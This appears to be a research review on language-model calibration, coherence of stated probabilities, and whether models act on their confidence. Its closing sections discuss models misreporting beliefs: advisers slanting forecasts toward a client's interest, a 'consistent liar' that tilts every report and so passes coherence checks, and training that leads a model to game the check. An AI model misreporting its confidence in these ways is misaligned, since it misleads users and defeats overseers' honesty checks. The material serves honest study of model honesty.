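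The method prompts a model for rival answers and for its confidence in each one separately, then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total if the total exceeds 100%. A second model gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. On trivia questions, the correction reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171, but without this weighting it raised the error to 0.358.

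The researchers then averaged the rescaled confidence with the share of sampled answers that agreed with the original, which lowered Qwen3-8B's error further, to 0.097. On a harder set of factual questions, rescaling lowered GPT-4.1's error from 0.547 to 0.164, and averaging lowered it to 0.089.

Those figures rely on token probabilities. Using only GPT-4.1's written confidence, the rescaled error was 0.213. The written confidence also scored only 0.61 at separating correct answers from wrong ones, where chance is 0.5. Rescaling can correct general overconfidence without showing which answers deserve more trust.

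The method assumes that mentioning an answer inflates the model's confidence in it, and that the inflation is about the same for all the rival answers. The evidence partly supports this. Total confidence tended to be higher when Qwen3-8B's original answer was wrong, as would be expected if mentioning an answer inflated confidence more on subjects where the model had less knowledge.

The study also directly compared which of ten candidate answers Qwen3-8B was most likely to write with which it rated most likely to be correct. The two matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

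### Training with proper scoring rules

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding only correct answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward doesn't discourage overconfidence.

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities for which the best strategy is to state the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the average penalty is

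p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Changing q doesn't affect the last term, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model can lower its average penalty by exaggerating its confidence. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.42 when it states 70% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for correctness and calibration in a method called RLCR. A correct answer earns one point, and the model loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a bad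 answer with low confidence.

Some proper scoring rules would create an incentive to choose an answer that is certainly wrong over one that might be right. If a model states confidence q, the logarithmic rule gives ln(q) for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer also earns one point. A certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence then scores zero, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

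The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which Damani and colleagues trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR also made the model more coherent, although the reward never compared one answer with another. On questions like those used in training, the model's confidence in rival answers added up to about 100%. On other datasets the totals were still too high, but closer to 100% than after training for correctness alone. Kato's result helps explain this, since a calibrated model's probabilities must be coherent on average.

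*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) used the logarithmic rule but avoided its problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence. The penalty for being certain and wrong had to be capped, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. Before training, Llama-3-8B had a calibration error of 0.35 on trivia questions, and its confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying correct answers. Training improved its calibration substantially, and the improvement carried over to other tasks.

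Both methods need questions with known answers. They also score each answer separately, so a model can still contradict itself wherever its calibration is imperfect.

### Training against exploitable probabilities

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed betting profit as a penalty in training. The penalty doesn't depend on correct answers, so developers can generate as many practice questions as they like. By de Finetti's theorem, a score of zero means that a coherent distribution fits all the replies, so no further test of the same replies can find a contradiction. Passing a list of separate rules, such as Paleka and colleagues', doesn't guarantee this.

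The penalty also changes smoothly with the probabilities, which makes it more suitable for training than a pass-or-fail score. Andrews suggests having a second model search for questions likely to produce contradictions, and wording each question in several ways so that training also penalizes sensitivity to phrasing.

Ordinary training on text can produce that sensitivity. Dragonevskiy describes a collection of writing by two equally common authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If the first usually writes formally and the second informally, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when the question is formal. This predicts the text well, but a user's writing style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the training never compares the model's answers to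 the formal and informal versions of the question.

Matta and colleagues trained a model to reduce the betting profit on four kinds of logically related questions, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. It improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. This comparison favors the new method, since that method trains for coherence. The result doesn't show that the model's probabilities are better calibrated or more accurate.

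In Dragonevskiy's experiments with small models, a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked before training by exploiting differences between question formats or between a claim and its opposite. A model can avoid such contradictions without being informative, for example by giving 50% to every claim and 50% to its opposite. Training against these bets reduced the profit from bets on a claim and its opposite about a hundredfold, but in half of the runs the model's answers became uninformative.

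Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented this collapse, and the model became more coherent without losing accuracy. The calibration term alone reduced the profit from opposites by a factor of about 2.4, but the improvement across question formats came from the penalty for exploitable bets.

At 7 billion parameters, the model's measured incoherence was close to zero, but it was almost completely certain on most questions. A model can be certain, wrong and perfectly coherent, like Andrews and Sarkar's forecaster who is certain of a 150% rise. A penalty for incoherence would not correct that mistake.

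The same limit applies to the inflation example. The contradiction disappears if the model gives inflation below 3% an 80% chance in both conversations, a 55% chance in both, or a 0% chance in both. Choosing among these requires evidence about inflation, so Andrews recommends adding the penalty to training on outcomes rather than replacing that training.

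## Whether models' choices follow their stated confidence

If a model gives inflation an 80% chance of staying below 3% but rejects a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if that happens, its choice conflicts with its stated probability. Answering a question, declining to answer and placing a bet all indicate a model's confidence, because each choice fits only some probabilities when we know the payoffs. A coherence check can therefore compare these choices with the model's stated confidence.

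Studies seem to disagree on whether models' choices follow their stated confidence. In some, models ignored heavy penalties for wrong answers or bet against their own forecasts. In others, confidence strongly influenced what the models did.

### What a choice implies about a probability

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns an average of

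p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k.

The expected score from answering is zero when the model's confidence p equals k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least that high. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 points and 99% for 100 points.

Two choices can set a lower and an upper limit on the confidence a model acts on. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that answers when the penalty for being wrong is 1 point but abstains when it is 3 points is acting as if its answer has a 50% to 75% chance of being right. If it also states 90% confidence, that statement conflicts with its choices.

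Bets also indicate what probability a model is acting on. A model that would buy the $1 inflation ticket at $0.50 but not at $0.60 is acting on a probability between 50% and 60%. In the earlier example, the model stated an 80% chance of inflation below 3%, but its histogram implied 55%. These betting choices would fit the histogram but not the stated 80%, so choices can help show which of two conflicting reports guides a model's behavior.

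These calculations assume that the model's utility is proportional to points or dollars. As with numerical forecasts, the best choice depends on the loss function. A risk-averse model would require a higher probability before answering or betting.

### Raising the penalty for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with their RiskEval procedure. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For each question, they told the model the scoring rule, allowed it to abstain and asked for its confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points.

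Stated confidence was nearly the same at every penalty, as it should be, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the share of questions that models abstained from answering also hardly changed, even though the confidence threshold for answering rises from 9% to 99% across these penalties.

The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. A choice is consistent if it is the best one given the model's stated confidence. The scores are average points divided by 1 + k, so a model that always abstained would score 0 and one that got every question wrong would score close to −1.

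| Model | Average stated confidence | Consistent choices | Score with its own choices | Score with the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

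For the last column, the researchers overrode each model's decision. They counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold, and treated every other question as an abstention. This improved all ten models' scores.

The improvement came mainly from answering fewer questions. Even with the rule imposed, every model scored below zero on this benchmark, so declining every question would have scored higher. Consistency can also be a misleading measure of good judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most consistent choices, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 73 points.

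Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this changed almost nothing. However, both versions of the prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged models to answer.

Asymmetric loss is one explanation for human forecasters' tilted predictions, and it might also explain a tilt in models' point answers. The models in RiskEval didn't change their confidence or their choices when told that errors would be heavily penalized, so they seem unlikely to be adjusting their forecasts for penalties that a user hasn't mentioned. They could still have a fixed tilt from training. RiskEval also penalized all wrong answers equally, so it didn't test whether a model would raise or lower its answer when errors in one direction were penalized more.

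### Stating the threshold directly

Models might ignore penalties because they don't work out the threshold, the confidence below which abstaining scores better than answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading only on accuracy rewards guessing, and they propose stating the threshold in the prompt. For example, a model would be told that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, and that it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%.

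*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Moon then tested three training stages of each of four small open models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

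In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, then asked whether to submit it, so the models didn't have to judge their own confidence. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average score was 0.04. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on its own answers still changed by only about 3 points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

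Training helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on prompts with confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%. The model had learned to abstain in response to particular wording rather than by comparing its confidence with the threshold.

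### Testing choices without knowing the costs

The tests described so far assume that the model accepts the stated payoffs as its own. Yamin and colleagues developed two tests that avoid this assumption. They ask a model for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, then check whether a roughly rational decision-maker who believed those probabilities could have made those decisions.

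*A model's choice should carry no information about the outcome beyond its stated probability.* Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it, so the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The model also diagnoses the disease in 20 of the patients, and 12 of those 20 are ill, compared with 18 of the other 80. The diagnoses help separate ill patients from healthy ones, which the identical probabilities can't do, so the model had information that the stated 30% left out.

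This test works regardless of how harmful each kind of wrong diagnosis is. A doctor who fears missing a disease will diagnose it at a lower probability than one who fears unnecessary treatment. But either doctor has the same reasons to diagnose two patients who are equally likely to be ill. If the doctor diagnoses only one of them, the choice must be random, so it can't help predict who is ill.

The argument assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. A model that was more willing to diagnose older patients because of their age, rather than because it thought they were more likely to be ill, could fail the test if older patients were ill more often.

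As a model's stated probability of disease rises, it should also shift toward actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. The models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Because nobody knows how a model values deferring, the test looks for any set of values under which the choices shift this way.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, pediatric fever and pediatric crying. They used GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. On the second, choices clearly changed in line with beliefs in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated this condition in only one, Llama on the fever cases.

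The failures on the first test were often small. To measure them, the researchers predicted each patient's condition first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama but only about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore contained most of the information behind their decisions.

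An honest model could fail the first test because of random variation. If it assesses the same patient slightly differently in each conversation, its decision provides a second reading of the case, and combining two readings usually gives a better prediction than using one. Rounding has a similar effect, since a model that assesses two patients at 28% and 32% may report 30% for both but still make different decisions about them.

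Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like a decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities, not that it is honest. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass, for example by making decisions that fit the false probabilities.

### The action-belief gap

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger mismatches, which they call an action-belief gap. They tested seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations.

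The first test was betting. The researchers began by giving models $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at either 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time, so they could do the calculation. The researchers then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They asked for the model's confidence, showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet.

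Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side favored by its own confidence, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. The bets were consistent in that their direction stayed largely the same when the researchers changed how much the models should value larger winnings.

Some of these mismatches may occur because models mistakenly bet on the more likely outcome instead of comparing their estimate with the market price. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market price implies 75%, the model should bet against the event, even though it expects the event to happen. The coin toss can't rule out this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A model might also reasonably treat the market price as evidence, but moving its estimate partway toward the price would make the best bet smaller without reversing it.

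In the second situation, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure.

In the third, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. A model should stick to the answers it is confident in and be more willing to change the others. Most models did this to some extent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

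Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the experiments and confidence measures, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Consistency correlated more strongly with task performance, at 0.51 on average. The individual correlations are very imprecise because only seven models were tested, but they give little reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its confidence.

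Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both may be partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may fail to capture what the model relies on when it acts. Or the model may have no fixed confidence, and its confidence may change with the task.

### Evidence that confidence drives choices

To show that confidence causes a choice, researchers have to change the confidence and see whether the choice changes too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured how the two were related and then ran this kind of test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

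Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence, measured as the token probability of its chosen answer and adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, more often when its original confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

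The causal test used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could change. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions on which it was confident, then subtracted its average activations over 25 questions on which it wasn't. The result was a pattern associated with high confidence, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activations as it processed new questions.

| Change to Gemma's activations | Abstention rate |
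|---|---|
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 66.5% |
| No change | 28.2% |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 7.0% |

This is good evidence that something in the pattern controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent the decision to abstain.

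Kumaran and colleagues also had models rate their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models the researchers analyzed, the ratings helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probabilities, which suggests that stated confidence is connected to behavior.

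Other studies have found similar results. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four datasets, and in all 16 combinations the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts that paid off if they succeeded at a task. Their decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, although every model was risk-averse.

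In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) used bets to reveal confidence that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one version, the three predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction, at even odds.

| Stake | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
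|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Large stakes were a useful sign of accuracy, but accuracy differed only slightly between the two groups with the smallest stakes, which contain more than half of the bets. Betting raised overall accuracy only from 79.1% to 81.5%, which was not statistically significant in this small pilot. The models also learned the results after each round, and many predictions were easy because some of the models they were betting on were much weaker than others. Todasco didn't ask for a separate probability, so the results show that stakes were related to accuracy but can't show whether they matched stated confidence.

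### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests required for a pass. Some required only that a model be more willing to act when it is more confident, while others required it to start acting at a particular probability.

| Study | Choice | Confidence measure | What the test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RiskEval) | Answer or abstain | Stated | Level |
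| Moon, main experiment | Answer or abstain | None needed | Response to a changing level |
| Pal and colleagues, betting | Side of a bet | Stated, token probability | Level |
| Pal and colleagues, search | Answer or search | Stated, token probability | Order |
| Kumaran and colleagues, free choice | Answer or abstain | Token probability, stated | Order |
| Todasco | Size of a bet | None | Order, judged by accuracy |

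Models generally did better on order than on level, and the same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, if a model always abstains on the 5% of questions it is least confident about, its confidence determines which questions it declines, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, but the penalty has no effect on how many it declines, as in RiskEval.

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues tested confidence levels by telling models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

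The prompts' wording also differed in ways that would affect how often models abstained. Kumaran and colleagues warned models that some questions might have no correct option and that "It's better to be safe than sorry", whereas RiskEval asked for the model's best answer. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

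Newer models also seem to be better at levels. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for probabilities and others for decisions. The researchers then tested whether they could predict all of a model's replies about a case from a single number, which they treated as the model's belief. This number predicted the most capable models' replies well, and the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power.

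They also described the same decision in three equivalent ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points or lost one. Weaker models acted at different probabilities depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability to place a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they show, came closest to the correct threshold in all three versions. Telling a recent model that one error is worse than another can therefore influence its choices, unlike the penalties in RiskEval.

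Smolin and Wilder also found that choices and probabilities from separate conversations may disagree partly because the model's reasoning differs between them. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning.

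## What a mismatch does and does not show about honesty

When a model's reports contradict each other, they can't all be accurate statements of a single belief. That alone doesn't show that the model is dishonest. It may have no settled belief to report, or it may be bad at putting its uncertainty into words. To distinguish these causes from deliberate misreporting, researchers have to vary the model's incentive to mislead people and see whether its reports change.

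### The argument in steps

Take the model that gave 1.8% as its median for inflation in 2027, although its histogram put only 20% of the probability below 2%. The case for dishonesty would go like this:

1. The replies disagree by more than random variation and rounding can explain.
2. No single probability distribution fits both.
3. The model has one belief about inflation and can put it into words.
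4. At least one reply is therefore not a plain statement of that belief.
5. The model gave that reply in order to mislead.

A researcher can confirm the disagreement by measurement only if the request asks for the median. Otherwise, a "best forecast" of 1.8% might be a legitimate low quantile of the stated distribution.

It is much harder to establish that the model has a single belief. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. None of them looks like a belief that the model was concealing when it gave the other two.

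A model could also hold incoherent beliefs and report them sincerely, as people do. Yamin and colleagues asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease. They then asked for the probability of the disease given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and for the probability of each value. The average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each value, should equal the first answer. The models' discrepancies were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on real cases. But models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this test, so incoherence is a poor sign that a model acts on different probabilities from the ones it states.

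Even if the model has one belief, the mismatch doesn't show which reply differs from it. The 1.8% could be too low, or the histogram too high. Human forecasters' histograms were often less accurate than their single-number forecasts.

The last step, from a false report to a dishonest one, needs separate evidence because a mismatch contains no information about intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the listener accept it.

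### Training that rewards guessing and sounding sure

Human forecasters may skew their predictions because of what their employers or clients reward. Training rewards language models for some replies over others, which could have a similar effect.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing made-up facts.

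This explains why a model gives a birthday it doesn't know. It doesn't explain why the model would state 95% confidence in that birthday, because the score is the same whatever confidence the model states. Nor does it explain an optimistic bias in numerical forecasts.

However, training on correctness does distort token probabilities. A model scored only on accuracy does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right, so training pushes that answer's token probability toward 100%, even if it is right only 60% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives this kind of sharpening as the reason reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. Training a model to imitate text has the opposite effect, because the best way to predict text is to match how often each answer appears.

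They tested this on Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. Further training on example answers cut its average calibration error over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. More reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers each made its confidence less reliable. Similarly, OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

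All of this evidence concerns token probabilities, and the evidence on stated confidence is less direct. In preference training, people or other models compare two replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer firm wording, the model will learn firm wording whether or not its answers are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports figures consistent with this. Average stated confidence was about 88% for the versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, but no more than 67% on any of four sets of questions for the versions trained only to predict text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the instruction-following versions also received other training.

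Researchers also describe the best-known earlier study, Tian and colleagues (2023), differently. Xie and colleagues cite it as showing that training on human feedback causes overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites it as showing that models trained this way can state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high when the prompt simply asks for it.

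So training could produce a tilt like the forecaster's. But the model could have that trained habit without any aim when it answers.

### What stated confidence tracks

A percentage looks like an estimate of the chance of being right. If it measures something else, it can conflict with the stated distribution without the model concealing anything.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a user or say "I don't know". The study compared how well stated confidence predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right, scoring each from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Across eight models and several prompts, the score for the choice was higher by 0.16 on average. When token probabilities were used in place of stated confidence,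 in models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the average difference was only 0.015.

Such a gap can have an innocent explanation. If a model withheld every answer with stated confidence below some level, its confidence would predict very well whether it answered, even if that confidence were only an estimate of correctness. To test this, the study removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a score of 0.49. The test relies on token probabilities capturing most of the model's information about correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models.

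The same separation appeared in Gemma 4 31B's activations, which the study recorded just after the model answered and before any mention of withholding answers. A simple probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with a score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. A stated confidence of 95% may therefore mean something closer to "I would stand by this answer" than "this answer has a 95% chance of being right".

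In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activations. The cosine similarity between the directions stayed below 0.04 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so the result shows only that the probes had little in common.

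The results also depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. When a model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This is another reason to ask for a confidence rating and a point answer separately.

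Some parts of a model seem to push stated confidence up. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters. After a model answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with the correct one and asked again for its confidence. In some cases, the model stated less confidence in the correct answer than it had in its own wrong one. The researchers traced these cases to a small network that makes up less than 0.6% of the connections they examined. Removing it eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

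They then adjusted ten components of this network while the models stated their confidence on a full set of factual questions. The best adjustment cut the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. As with rescaling, a lower calibration error doesn't show that the models became better at recognizing their mistakes.

Stated confidence may not measure an internal state by degrees. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that, in the models and task tested, stated confidence acted as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. Probes could detect that a calculation was running on corrupted input, but stated confidence did not reflect the resulting errors.

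A model's account of its reasons can be incomplete too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompts. In 23% of the cases where this greatly changed the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to reflect it. Changes in the forecasts correlated much more strongly with changes in the model's activations (rank correlation 0.57) than with changes in its written reasoning (0.22).

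Researchers usually train probes using the correct answers. Yamin and colleagues point out that this adds outside information, so a probe's output can't simply be treated as the model's belief. A mismatch between that output and the model's stated confidence therefore doesn't establish that the model knows the right probability and states a different one. The activations may contain clues to correctness that the model has never learned to use when it states its confidence. In that case the mismatch is a failure of self-knowledge, and the argument for dishonesty fails at step 3.

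### Changing the motive

An experiment can separate motive from error by changing who benefits from the answer while keeping the evidence the same. The table shows invented results for inflation in 2027, averaged over many conversations.

| Who the forecast is for | Median given as a single number | Median of the histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| A bond fund that benefits from low inflation | 2.0% | 2.6% |
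| A firm that sells protection against inflation | 2.9% | 2.6% |

We would not expect random variation or trouble with histograms to follow the client's interests. A fixed habit from training would leave the single number 0.2 points below the histogram in every row. Only a response to the audience would move the number in opposite directions for the two clients while the histogram stayed the same.

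If the histogram also moved, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be slanting both reports or might have taken the client's identity as evidence about inflation. Ren and colleagues faced this problem when designing their benchmark, and excluded prompts with phrases such as "new evidence suggests" because these could change what a model believes. The prompt also shouldn't include a request for an optimistic figure, since a model that then gives one is following instructions.

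A researcher could vary the stated penalty for errors in the same way, telling the model in one condition that a forecast above the outcome is three times as bad as one below it. The histogram shouldn't change, but the point answer should fall unless the request names the median. A sensible forecaster would respond the same way, so this result would identify a cause of the tilt without showing a fault in the model.

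Several studies have run parts of this design. The closest is *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses Crawford and Sobel's standard economic model of advice. An adviser knows a number and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses a number. The adviser wants the listener to choose a number higher than the true one by a fixed amount. In theory, if the listener understands this, the adviser can credibly communicate only a vague range.

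Eight language models played the adviser in 39,569 calls. By default, they reported the true number plus their assigned bias. If the true number was 0.40 and the bias was 0.10, they reported 0.50. The favored outcome therefore shifted the point answer by a predictable amount. A listener unaware of the bias would be misled, but one who knew its size could subtract it and recover the true number.

When the prompt gave the number of ranges that the theory predicts, models with strong reasoning could work out the ranges and use them. The strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. But in 29 of 32 comparisons, this strategy left the adviser worse off than before, so the experiment can't show what models would do when being vague benefits the adviser. The models also knew the true number with no uncertainty, so there was no distribution to compare with the message.

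In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems under two prompts, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 4% of its replies when the prompt praised confidence, compared with 13% to 17% when it praised caution, and made 8 confident errors instead of 4. With 24 replies per condition at each of two levels of reasoning effort, a difference of four errors could easily be due to chance. The prompts also openly asked for different styles, so the change in the model's wording is weak evidence of a motive to mislead.

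Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule under which reporting one's real belief is the best strategy. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did between identical requests, while those from Llama 4 Scout changed considerably more. The two stronger models may already have been reporting their real beliefs, or they may have ignored the rule, as the models in RiskEval ignored penalties for wrong answers.

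None of these experiments collected both a point answer and a stated distribution while varying the motive. Doing so would require little more than a coherence check with a sentence added to each prompt to vary the motive.

### The consistent liar

Passing the check doesn't prove that a model is honest. Suppose a model's belief about inflation has a median of 2.9%, but the model shifts the whole distribution down by half a percentage point before answering. It reports a median of 2.4%, a histogram that is half a point too low, and a correspondingly higher probability that inflation will be below 3%. These reports are all consistent with one another. The model doesn't need to remember earlier conversations to stay consistent, because it applies the same rule in each one.

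Training on the check could accidentally produce a model that passes it but still gives tilted forecasts. Suppose a model predicts 2.4% but states a histogram with a median of 2.9%, and developers penalize the gap. The model can avoid the penalty by raising the prediction or lowering the histogram. If the people rating its replies also prefer lower, more reassuring forecasts, lowering the histogram earns more reward. The check would then no longer detect the tilt, even though the prediction hadn't changed.

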